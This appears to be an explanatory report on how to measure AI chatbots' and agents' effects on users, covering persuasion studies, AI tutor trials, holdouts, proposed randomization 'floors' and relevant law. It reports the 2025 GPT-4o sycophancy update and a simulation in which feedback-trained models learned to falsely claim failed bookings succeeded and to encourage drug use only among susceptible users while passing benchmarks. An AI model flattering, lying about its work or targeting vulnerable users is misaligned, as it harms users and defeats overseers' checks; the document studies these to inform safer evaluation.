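Much of the persuasive effect fades over time. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted its participants again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

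A survey taken right after the conversation therefore overstated the lasting influence of AI nearly sevenfold. But someone who uses a chatbot every day may discuss the same subject many times, and these experiments don't show whether the effects accumulate. The participants were paid volunteers, and few people would choose to spend 15 minutes debating policy with a chatbot.

The results also depend on the version of the model. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, while an August 2024 version moved them 8.6. The two versions were thought to be the same size and differed in their *post-training*, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. By comparison, the researchers predicted that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. An update that users barely notice can therefore increase a system's influence by more than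 a third. The share of claims that were accurate was also about 13 percentage points lower in the newer version.

Users are unlikely to spot that kind of change. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). A company that relied on user ratings to check an update could miss a large drop in accuracy.

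### Chatbots and loneliness

In longer studies of chatbots, randomized and unrandomized evidence are easily mixed up. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (open-ended, personal or non-personal).

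People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. However, participants chose how long to chat. Someone who had a bad breakup in week two might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this doesn't account for anything that happened afterwards.

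Every group used a chatbot, so the study also can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) includes the missing comparison. Its researchers assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do a control activity without AI. They also looked at whether the effects depended on how human the chatbot seemed to participants, but this perception, too, was one that participants brought with them or developed, and the researchers didn't assign it.

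The ChatGPT study's comparison of voice and text did use random assignment. People assigned the engaging voice scored 0.03 points lower than text users on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. These differences are small, and the analysis adjusts for time spent chatting, which was itself affected by the assigned mode. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so a text user who chatted for six minutes a day was unusually keen, while a voice user who did so was typical. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore means comparing different sorts of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

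Researchers who have only records of use can still estimate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain a pattern away. Švihrová and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including the *E-value*, which equals *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)) for a risk ratio *R* above 1. Suppose heavy users of a chatbot are 1.5 times as likely as light users to become isolated. The E-value is then about 2.4, so a hidden cause could account for the whole difference if it were associated with both heavy use and isolation by a factor of 2.4 each. Losing a job or a partner could plausibly have associations that strong, and a chat log may contain no record of either.

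### AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors last longer and measure what students learn, which matters in itself. Four reports from 2026 reach different conclusions even about whether tutors help. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in which teachers in Sierra Leone built half of their weekly math lessons around a tutoring mode in Gemini, Google's chatbot. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a study of struggling students in Tennessee who practiced on the exercise website Khan Academy and could ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help.

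The other two trials took place at universities. Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a tutor inside the course websites of a large US public university (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors build AI tools for their own classes (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*).

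| Setting | Size | Randomized unit | Duration | Effect on scores or grades (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, grades 7–8 | 1,763 students | 48 classrooms | 8 weeks | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, grades 6–8 | 18 schools | 53 school grades | 2 school years | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| One US university | 2,379 students | 30 instructors | 1 semester | −0.37 in sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |
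| 19 universities | 7,200 students | 55 classes | 3 semesters | +0.26 to +0.32 |

The trials randomized classrooms, grades or instructors, so they provide far less information than if they had randomized the same number of students individually. In Sierra Leone, the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, which includes both a trivial gain and a very large one. In the single-university trial, the estimate for all courses together is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

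Gains in Sierra Leone also varied with students' initial math skill, rising by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of skill. A student who started one standard deviation above the average would have gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and one who started equally far below it only about 0.06. An app that used the tutor with everyone because it worked on average would do little for the students who most needed to catch up. Google tested its own product, but it preregistered the trial and paid an outside firm to write and run the exams.

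Oreopoulos and Low randomized what Tennessee students did in the daily remedial math sessions that both groups already had. They introduced Khan Academy exercises and an AI tutor, Khanmigo, together, and most of the benefit may have come from the exercises, since the gains were about what other research predicts for Khan Academy without AI. The typical student sent Khanmigo no messages on two-thirds of practice days. Even when an exercise session included an error, the typical student used the tutor only 17% of the time. Most messages were either answers of a word or two or ready-made prompts that students had clicked on.

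To find out what the AI adds, researchers have to randomize it separately. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomized AI help among more than 6,000 middle-school students on another practice platform. Some students got help from an AI and others got only the platform's ordinary support. The researchers also randomized whether students had to master one type of problem before moving on. Students with the AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. On a test a week later, the results were most encouraging when the AI was part of mastery practice, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material that students had practiced.

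Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a tutor might do harm by reducing students' engagement with their coursework. Students with access to the tutor viewed fewer course pages, and their recorded participation in online activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Some of that drop is harmless, since a student who asks the tutor for a deadline doesn't need to look it up. But participation included quizzes, discussions and submitted assignments. About 74% of students' requests sought information, explanations or solutions, while 11% involved practice and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college. If missed quizzes counted toward the final grade, some of the loss may reflect missed work rather than reduced learning.

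Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using proctored exams that students took without AI. They attribute their positive result to letting instructors design the tools. This can't be the whole explanation, because instructors in Liu and colleagues' trial also had some control. They chose which course materials the tutor could use and whether it taught directly or coached. The instructors at the 19 universities did more, building role-plays, simulations and exam practice, and often requiring students to attempt a problem before the AI would help. They were also willing to do that work, so a university that made everyone use AI might not get the same result.

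That trial is another reason to be cautious about relying on user opinion. Among students who answered a survey, 16 times as many said the AI aids had improved their experience as said the aids had made it worse. But the survey had no comparison group, and fewer than half of the students answered it. Satisfaction didn't rise in the ordinary course evaluations, which classes without AI also completed.

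Even studies by the same researcher can reach different results. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts a study in which an AI assistant hurt college students' grades with another in which a little AI-powered math practice seemed to help struggling middle schoolers. A school can't tell whether a particular tutor helps its own students just from an average measured elsewhere.

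### An update that users liked in tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tried the update on users first. Some of its testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that good results in A/B tests persuaded the company to go ahead. These tests were randomized, but they measured whether people liked the model in the short term, and people often like flattery.

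The same preference had shaped the model's training. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and says it will give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Thumbs-up ratings are a proximal outcome, so they can rise while the outcome that matters, such as the quality of the advice, gets worse. A floor on exploration would have let OpenAI measure the effect on thumbs-up ratings more precisely, but it would not have revealed this problem.

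Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes had each looked beneficial but together may have made the model sycophantic. Testing changes one at a time can't reveal such an interaction. To detect it, the company has to give some users the whole combination and measure more than their approval.

The records of the episode describe the model's behavior well but contain little about how users' lives changed. Complaints came from people who noticed the flattery, so the users most taken in by it had the least reason to complain. Estimating the harm would require randomly choosing some users to keep the older version and comparing them over time with users who got the new one, on outcomes such as rash decisions or conflicts with family.

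### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Simulations suggest that training on user feedback could lead to behavior that is worse than flattery and does not show up in averages. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

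In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users gave low ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence. Some of them rated it highly when it encouraged them, and the model learned to do so. When only 2% of users rated encouragement highly, the model identified them from hints in their background and gave everyone else normal advice.

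Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect this. With 2% of users open to manipulation, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up to three quarters of the data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead.

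An ordinary experiment could also miss harm to so few people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a therapy chatbot's users would relapse into drug use within a month without manipulation, and that manipulation raises this to 40% among the susceptible 2%. The overall rate would rise only from 10% to 10.6%, and a trial would need about 40,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If researchers knew in advance who the susceptible people were and tested only them, about 30 in each group would be enough. Researchers still need to randomize, but they also need to decide beforehand which vulnerable groups to examine.

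Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings is unrealistic. In that setting, people who follow bad advice enjoy the result and rate the model more highly. Nobody knows how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. The researchers obtained similar results with a second family of models, but all the models were small by current standards. The simulations show that ordinary feedback training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does.

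These experiments also show a risk of exploration. The model discovered manipulative replies through random variation alone, and training then reinforced the ones that got good ratings. Williams and colleagues expect better exploration methods to find more effective manipulation. Unlike a walking app, which can only try prompts that someone has approved, a chatbot that explores freely can produce replies that nobody would have permitted.

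### Holdouts and random traffic

Internet companies have long used continuing randomization to measure their own influence. In a *holdout*, the company keeps a randomly chosen group of users or share of decisions on a baseline for comparison with the rest. The music service Pandora ran a similar experiment with advertising, keeping nearly 35 million listeners for 21 months in nine groups that heard different numbers of ads. Each additional ad reduced listening by three times as much as a one-month test would have indicated, because people gave up on the service gradually.

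A company can randomize individual decisions instead. In 2009, Yahoo's home page showed randomly chosen news stories on a share of visits, and researchers used the records for off-policy evaluation of new algorithms. With about 20 stories to choose from, only about one record in 20 matched a new algorithm's choice. Yahoo had tens of millions of records, so it still had more than enough matches, but a coaching app with 100 users would have far too few.

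Companies seldom publish how much they lose by randomizing what users see or by keeping a holdout group, but the loss can be estimated. If random stories get half as many clicks as chosen ones, showing random stories on 1% of visits loses 0.5% of clicks. With a 1% holdout, a company loses on average 1% of the benefit its system brings. People in a permanent holdout miss all of the benefit if the system is good for them, and avoid all of the harm if it isn't.

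People may react very badly to such experiments, as Facebook discovered. For a week in January 2012, its researchers left out some of the posts containing positive or negative words from the news feeds of 689,003 users. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. When the study appeared in 2014, it caused an outcry, mainly because Facebook had relied on its general terms of use instead of asking the people involved. The journal later published a statement of concern about consent and the lack of a chance to opt out. Yet Facebook's ranking algorithm was already selecting which friends' posts people saw, and without random variation nobody could have learned how small this effect was.

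No AI company appears to have published results from a long-term holdout for its assistant or agents. Pandora's experience suggests that such a holdout could reveal effects that a few weeks of A/B testing would miss. An AI company would have to choose the baseline carefully, because comparing current users with a group that keeps last year's model measures the effect of a year's changes rather than the effect of having an assistant.

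### Experiments on systems that keep changing

AI systems often change before researchers can publish a trial of them, and sometimes during the trial. In Sierra Leone, students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three, so the trial estimated the effect of a mixture of the two. In Tennessee, Khan Academy set its tutor to open by default in January 2026. In both cases, comparing students with and without the tutor is still fair, but comparing results before and after the change doesn't isolate the effect of the change, because students were also further into the school year.

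One solution is a trial that keeps running and adds new models as they appear. *StudentBench* (2026) is such a trial, and it found equal learning gains from AI and human tutors on material for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. Its researchers randomly assign students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and they divide the AI group among the models available at the time. Analysts who compare a new model with an old one should use only students who joined in the same period, as in drug trials that recruit for years.

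Much less evidence of this kind exists for coaching by language models. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) combines a contextual bandit with messages written by a language model, and reviews earlier attempts. In one, Jörke and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate a counseling style called motivational interviewing with 16 people, and it kept a supportive tone in 84% of what it wrote. Haag and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide when to message imaginary heart patients and to write the messages, which scored higher than health professionals' messages for appropriateness and likely effectiveness. Neither result shows whether a language model's messages get people to walk further.

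A micro-randomized trial could test that. At each decision point, the app would choose with equal probability among sending nothing, sending a message from a fixed list, and letting the model write one. If decision points were independent, the trial would need about 18,800 of them, or 135 people with 140 each, for an 80% chance of detecting that model-written messages were better than fixed ones by 0.05 standard deviations. The result would apply only to the model and instructions used, so the researchers would have to save both, along with the text of every message, and start a new comparison whenever the model changed.

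## Applying a floor to an AI agent: the design and the case for and against

Nobody appears to have proposed exploration floors for AI agents that influence people, though some researchers have come close. Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, want large platforms to keep a random holdout of users and regularly compare its mental health and social trust with everyone else's. They count ChatGPT as a platform, but their method randomizes people instead of decisions. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, apply the micro-randomized trial to AI agents. At each eligible step, they flip a fair coin to decide, for example, whether a reviewer checks the agent's next action. They test whether checking helps the agent finish its task, and the customers it serves are simulated. Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, use the term "exploration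 floor" for a system that acts on people, but those people are simulated borrowers who are behind on their loans.

The case for a floor in an AI coach or assistant is therefore an argument by analogy with health trials.

### How far the analogy with health trials holds

A health trial starts with a short list of options, but a language model can write almost anything, so no floor can give every possible reply a minimum probability. Language models choose their words partly at random, but this doesn't create a floor, because a coach could word its encouragement in many ways without ever staying silent. A floor needs options that people have defined in advance, such as "encourage" and "only inform", and a record of the probability the system gave each.

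A trial also has a main outcome, but people may use the same assistant for work, relationships, shopping and emotional support, and what it learns in one role can shape its influence in another (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*). The paper adds that a change in a user isn't evidence of harm by itself, since advice is often meant to change what people believe or do. Somebody has to decide which changes count as good or bad before a floor can be used to measure them. That decision is much easier for a walking coach than for a general assistant.

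A trial team and a company running an AI agent also have different interests. The trial team wants to find out whether its app works, its participants have consented, and an ethics committee has reviewed the plan. The company may earn more when users chat longer or buy something. If the company alone picks the options and the outcome to measure, and decides who sees the results, its floor may produce good evidence about sales and none about users' welfare.

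Finally, unlike a trial, a product usually has no end date, so the losses from a floor continue. The need for evidence may continue too, because each new version of the model can influence people differently.

The analogy works best when an agent contacts people on its own initiative, because it can then either send a message or stay silent, as a health app can. When a user has asked a question, the agent cannot reasonably stay silent, so the comparison has to be between two acceptable ways of answering.

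### A coach with a million users

Suppose an AI coach decides once a day, for 30 days, whether to prompt each of its million users. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.01 standard deviations. The power formula that Yao and colleagues derived for clipped algorithms gives a floor of 0.26%, about a hundredth of the floor needed in their simulated trial with 20 users. The table also gives the floor for smaller groups of users, and for an effect five times as large.

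| Group | People | Floor for an effect of 0.01 | Floor for an effect of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000,000 | 0.26% | 0.01% |
| 10% of users | 100,000 | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 2% of users | 20,000 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 1% of users | 10,000 | impossible | 1.1% |
| 0.1% of users | 1,000 | impossible | 12% |

Measuring the average effect burdens users very little. With a floor of 0.26%, the coach makes about 79,000 forced choices in a month, or one for every 13 users. Measuring the same small effect in 2% of users takes a similar number of forced choices, about 93,000, but they all fall on 20,000 people, each of whom gets the option that looks worse on four or five days of the month.

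For 1% of users, even a coin flip every day wouldn't be enough to detect an effect of 0.01. Over a year, a floor of 2.2% would be enough for that group, and 1.1% for the group twice as large, if the effect stayed the same. A company could therefore keep a low floor and wait for the answer, but any harm the prompts were doing to those people would continue in the meantime.

Correlated outcomes can raise these figures, depending on how the coach randomizes. People who walk a lot on Monday, for example, tend to walk a lot on Tuesday. If the coach randomizes anew each day, this correlation has little effect, because a forced choice is as likely to fall on a person's active days as on their inactive ones. Yao and colleagues simulated users with this kind of correlation, and clipped algorithms still reached about 80% power.

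If the coach instead makes one draw per person and keeps it all month, the 30 days no longer provide 30 separate comparisons. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two of a person's days, the required floor for all users rises from 0.26% to 2.6%, and the company can't study any group smaller than about 10% of its users. The figures also rise if the coach learns from everyone's pooled data, since early chance results then affect what all users receive.

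If the true effect is 0.005 instead of the assumed 0.01, the floor for all users has to be 1.1%. A company that doesn't know how large the effect will be might reasonably start at 1%, which gives a user with one decision a day three or four forced choices a year.

### Which of an agent's choices should have a floor

An agent may make many decisions in one conversation, such as what to ask, what to look up, and when to suggest something. If it makes 20 decisions with a 10% floor on the less favored option each time, it will follow its preferred path throughout in only 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, of conversations. The average conversation will contain two forced departures, which may not fit together. For example, the agent might ask whether a user's knee still hurts and then have to ignore the answer, which is less helpful than never asking.

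If the agent randomizes only once, at the start of the conversation, with the same 10% floor, it follows the preferred path in 90% of conversations. To match that rate with a floor at all 20 steps, the company would have to lower the floor to about 0.5% per step.

Randomizing every step also provides little direct evidence about whole conversations. Even if a fair coin decides each of 20 steps, any particular sequence of choices occurs in only about one in a million conversations. Sawarni and colleagues deal with this by modeling the contribution of each single intervention, which requires assumptions that randomization can't guarantee. Health researchers face the same difficulty. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) warns that probability weights can become highly variable when a trial has many decision points.

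So a floor belongs on a few high-level choices:

- whether to contact the user at all
- whether to argue for a course of action or only set out the facts
- whether to use what the user revealed in earlier conversations

The model then writes freely within the chosen option. Someone should check samples of the text, because a model told only to inform may still include a recommendation, which would make the measured difference between informing and persuading too small.

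Researchers already randomize at this level. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* describes a 30-day study that randomly picks one of five methods to produce each participant's message each day. The methods include a bandit alone, a language model alone, and the two combined. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a HeartSteps trial with heart patients that randomizes activity suggestions, morning messages and planning prompts, but gives everyone weekly reflection and the in-app features.

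*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) shows how to break down a language-model coach in this way. The study left the text generator alone and examined two choices: which tool the coach used, if any, and whether it answered briefly or in detail. Seven students rated 280 of its replies. Always using a tool looked best on average but seemed to make things worse for people with low health literacy and high self-confidence. With seven students divided among four types, one or two people could account for that result.

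An agent with a floor should save the probability of each choice when it makes it. Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate the coach's probabilities afterwards from its logs, and their estimates for the choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. Errors that large distort the weights used in off-policy evaluation.

### What users and auditors would gain

Even a company with logs from a million users may need random choices to estimate the effects of its actions. In Prado and colleagues' simulation, a lender contacts difficult cases more intensively, partly because of factors missing from its records. Methods that relied on the logs underestimated the value of home visits by about a fifth. Several of the simpler methods gave very similar estimates, so the similarity was no sign that the estimates were right. Estimates based only on randomized decisions avoided the large error,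 though their intervals were about three times as wide. A coach could create the same problem by prompting people more when they sound discouraged, if the analyst's data don't record how they sounded.

Random choices with known probabilities are also useful to outsiders. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) reuses data from a trial of Drink Less, an alcohol-reduction app, to evaluate new rules for sending notifications. Because the original team had fixed the probabilities, the later researchers didn't need a model of how people respond. An outside auditor could use an AI coach's records in the same way.

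More data may not help auditors much without random variation. In *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms* (2023), Lubin and Gilbert compare this to giving researchers the results of a drug trial without telling them who took the drug. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) concludes that experiments on the platforms may be the only reliable way to audit what recommendation algorithms do to people. In *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (2024), Thorburn, Stray and Bengani think the same basic point applies to generative AI.

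A floor may also help analysts detect harm to a small group sooner. Suppose prompts make life worse by 0.05 standard deviations for 2% of the coach's users, and the coach prompts them nearly every day. A 1% floor on silence would produce about 200 silent decisions a day in that group. After 16 days, an analyst who examined the group would have an 80% chance of detecting the harm. Li, Jiang and Liu warn that averages can hide a harmed subgroup but that badly designed subgroup analysis produces unreliable findings. An analyst who checked 50 groups would need a stricter threshold and about five weeks to detect the harm. That is still faster than waiting for complaints from people who may not know that the prompts are the cause.

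### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to a floor is that it deliberately makes the service worse. It does, but how much worse depends on how high the floor is and which decisions it applies to. With a 1% floor on whether to prompt, users lose about 1% of the benefit of the right choice, while a 10% floor at each of 20 steps would disrupt most conversations. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a trade-off between reward and coverage of the alternatives, which a company can adjust with a single "greediness" setting. A company could publish its floor along with an estimate of what users lose.

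A more serious worry is that randomization could harm people, because even a tiny floor forces many choices across a million users. Suppose a 0.26% floor makes the coach send 79,000 prompts in a month when it would otherwise have stayed silent. A harm that follows one prompt in 10,000 would then affect about eight people. The company would have to exclude prompts that could do such harm or, where silence is safe, apply the floor only to staying silent, so that nobody receives a prompt because of the floor.

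A floor could also become a pretext for experiments that users never agreed to. Large platforms already run hundreds of experiments every week, according to Thorburn and colleagues, and rely on their terms of service for permission. A floor would add little to what they can already do, but it might make experimenting on people seem more respectable. A company could limit that risk by publishing in advance which choices it randomizes, at what probabilities and for what purpose, and by letting users opt out. Any other experiment would need its own justification.

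False assurance is harder to address, because a precise measurement of the wrong outcome can make a harmful agent look safe. In Prado and colleagues' simulation, home visits ranked last among the lender's options on a score based on recovered debts, but first on cash received. Neither measure included what the visits cost or how they affected borrowers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that AI systems trained for users' short-term satisfaction may eventually undermine users' power to run their own lives. If satisfaction were the outcome measured under the floor, such a system would appear successful.

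Asking users what they think of the agent isn't enough either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which personalizing an AI agent's arguments to people's context gave it more influence over their decisions, but they didn't consider it any more trustworthy, competent or correct. The paper recommends measuring influence directly, for example by how far people move from their first judgment toward the agent's recommendation.

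The best reply is to have someone outside the company choose at least one outcome. Lubin and Gilbert suggest short, established questionnaires, such as a two-question screen for depression. But nobody will answer those after every prompt, and a single prompt is unlikely to change the answers. A floor therefore can't provide all the evidence an auditor needs.

### Holdouts, periodic trials, silence and bans

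A holdout is better at detecting slow effects. In the million-user example, the company would make one draw per person and keep to it for the whole month, leaving 26,000 people without prompts. This requires ten times as many days without prompts as the floor does, but it shows the company what a month of prompting does, including any fatigue or loneliness that builds up. Lubin and Gilbert would return a product to its last tested version if a holdout revealed harm. They suggest duties that grow with the number of monthly users, from a plan for measuring harm at 1 million, which is all the coach would need, to monthly assessments at 100 million.

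Outside researchers can run periodic trials without a company's help. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers recruited 2,895 ChatGPT users who were willing to stop using AI assistants for $40 a week. They asked a random subset to stop for 14 days and the rest to stop for one day. This design can measure the effect of giving up assistants on people who will accept that payment, but it can't isolate the effect of any one thing an assistant does. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) adds that participants in long studies drop out, and that people use a chatbot differently when they know someone is recording them.

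Auditors can also investigate without involving any users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes accounts run by AI agents that behave identically but differ in a trait such as stated age. Auditors can use these accounts to test whether a platform treats teenagers differently, but not to learn how that treatment affects teenagers.

An agent could have a floor on the "do nothing" option alone, which would guarantee a minimum probability of silence. This would be enough to measure the effect of the prompts the agent chooses to send, which is what an auditor most needs to know. The silent moments have to be random, because if the coach were silent every Sunday, nobody could separate the effect of silence from the effect of Sundays. By contrast, Prado and colleagues' design randomizes among four kinds of contact but never includes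 "no contact", so those random choices alone can't show whether borrowers would have been better off if the lender had left them alone.

For some tactics, a ban is better than measurement. A company doesn't need an experiment to decide that its coach mustn't invent a medical emergency to get someone walking. Bans work best when a reviewer can recognize the tactic. A model may also achieve the same result with a different tactic, as one did in the simulated booking task.

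| Approach | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Floor on both options | The effect of one more or one fewer prompt | Misses effects that build up slowly |
| Floor on silence only | The effect of the prompts the agent chooses to send | Shows nothing about prompts it has stopped sending |
| Holdout | The effect of months of prompting | The same people go without throughout |
| Periodic trial | The effect of one version, or of having no agent | Misses changes between trials |
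| Ban | Nothing | Covers only tactics that someone has foreseen |

These approaches work well together. A company could ban the worst tactics, keep a 1% floor on silence for everyday monitoring, and run a holdout for outcomes that take months to change. If that monitoring suggested harm to a small group, a supervised trial with the group's consent would be better than raising everyone's floor to 15%.

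### What the law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It also bans systems that do such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and they apply even if the company didn't intend the harm. A floor therefore may not include such a tactic, however low its probability. Measurement would be most useful for influence that does less harm, which may still be legal.

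Articles 60 and 61 cover tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before release. The company needs an approved plan and, in nearly all cases, informed consent from the people it tests. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. These articles have applied since August 2, 2026.

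The EU AI Act's rules on real-world testing don't fit a permanent floor in a product that is already on sale, and an ordinary walking coach isn't high-risk under the Act. High-risk systems include AI tutors that grade students and systems meant to influence how people vote. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set December 2, 2027 as the date when the main duties for those systems start. Under the new *Article 60a*, member states may also allow real-world tests of AI in certain regulated products, such as vehicles.

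The EU AI Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, as Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) shows. EU data protection law also applies, with stricter rules for health data.

In the United States, the main federal rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, apply to studies that a federal agency conducts or funds. These studies usually need ethics board review and informed consent, though a board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. The FDA has similar rules for clinical studies of medical products, whoever pays for them. A private company that randomizes prompts in a wellness app often falls outside both sets of rules, although consumer protection law still forbids it to deceive users. Some states regulate more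 research than the federal rules do. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to all human research in the state.

None of these laws requires a floor, and courts might strike down an American law that did. Thorburn and colleagues think that forcing a platform to change how it ranks content, even for a temporary experiment in the public interest, could violate the First Amendment. They also see a danger in laws that only require companies to publish the experiments they choose to run, as a Minnesota law passed in 2024 does for social media, because a company can avoid running a test if it fears what the results might show. They therefore want people outside the platforms to have some power to start experiments.
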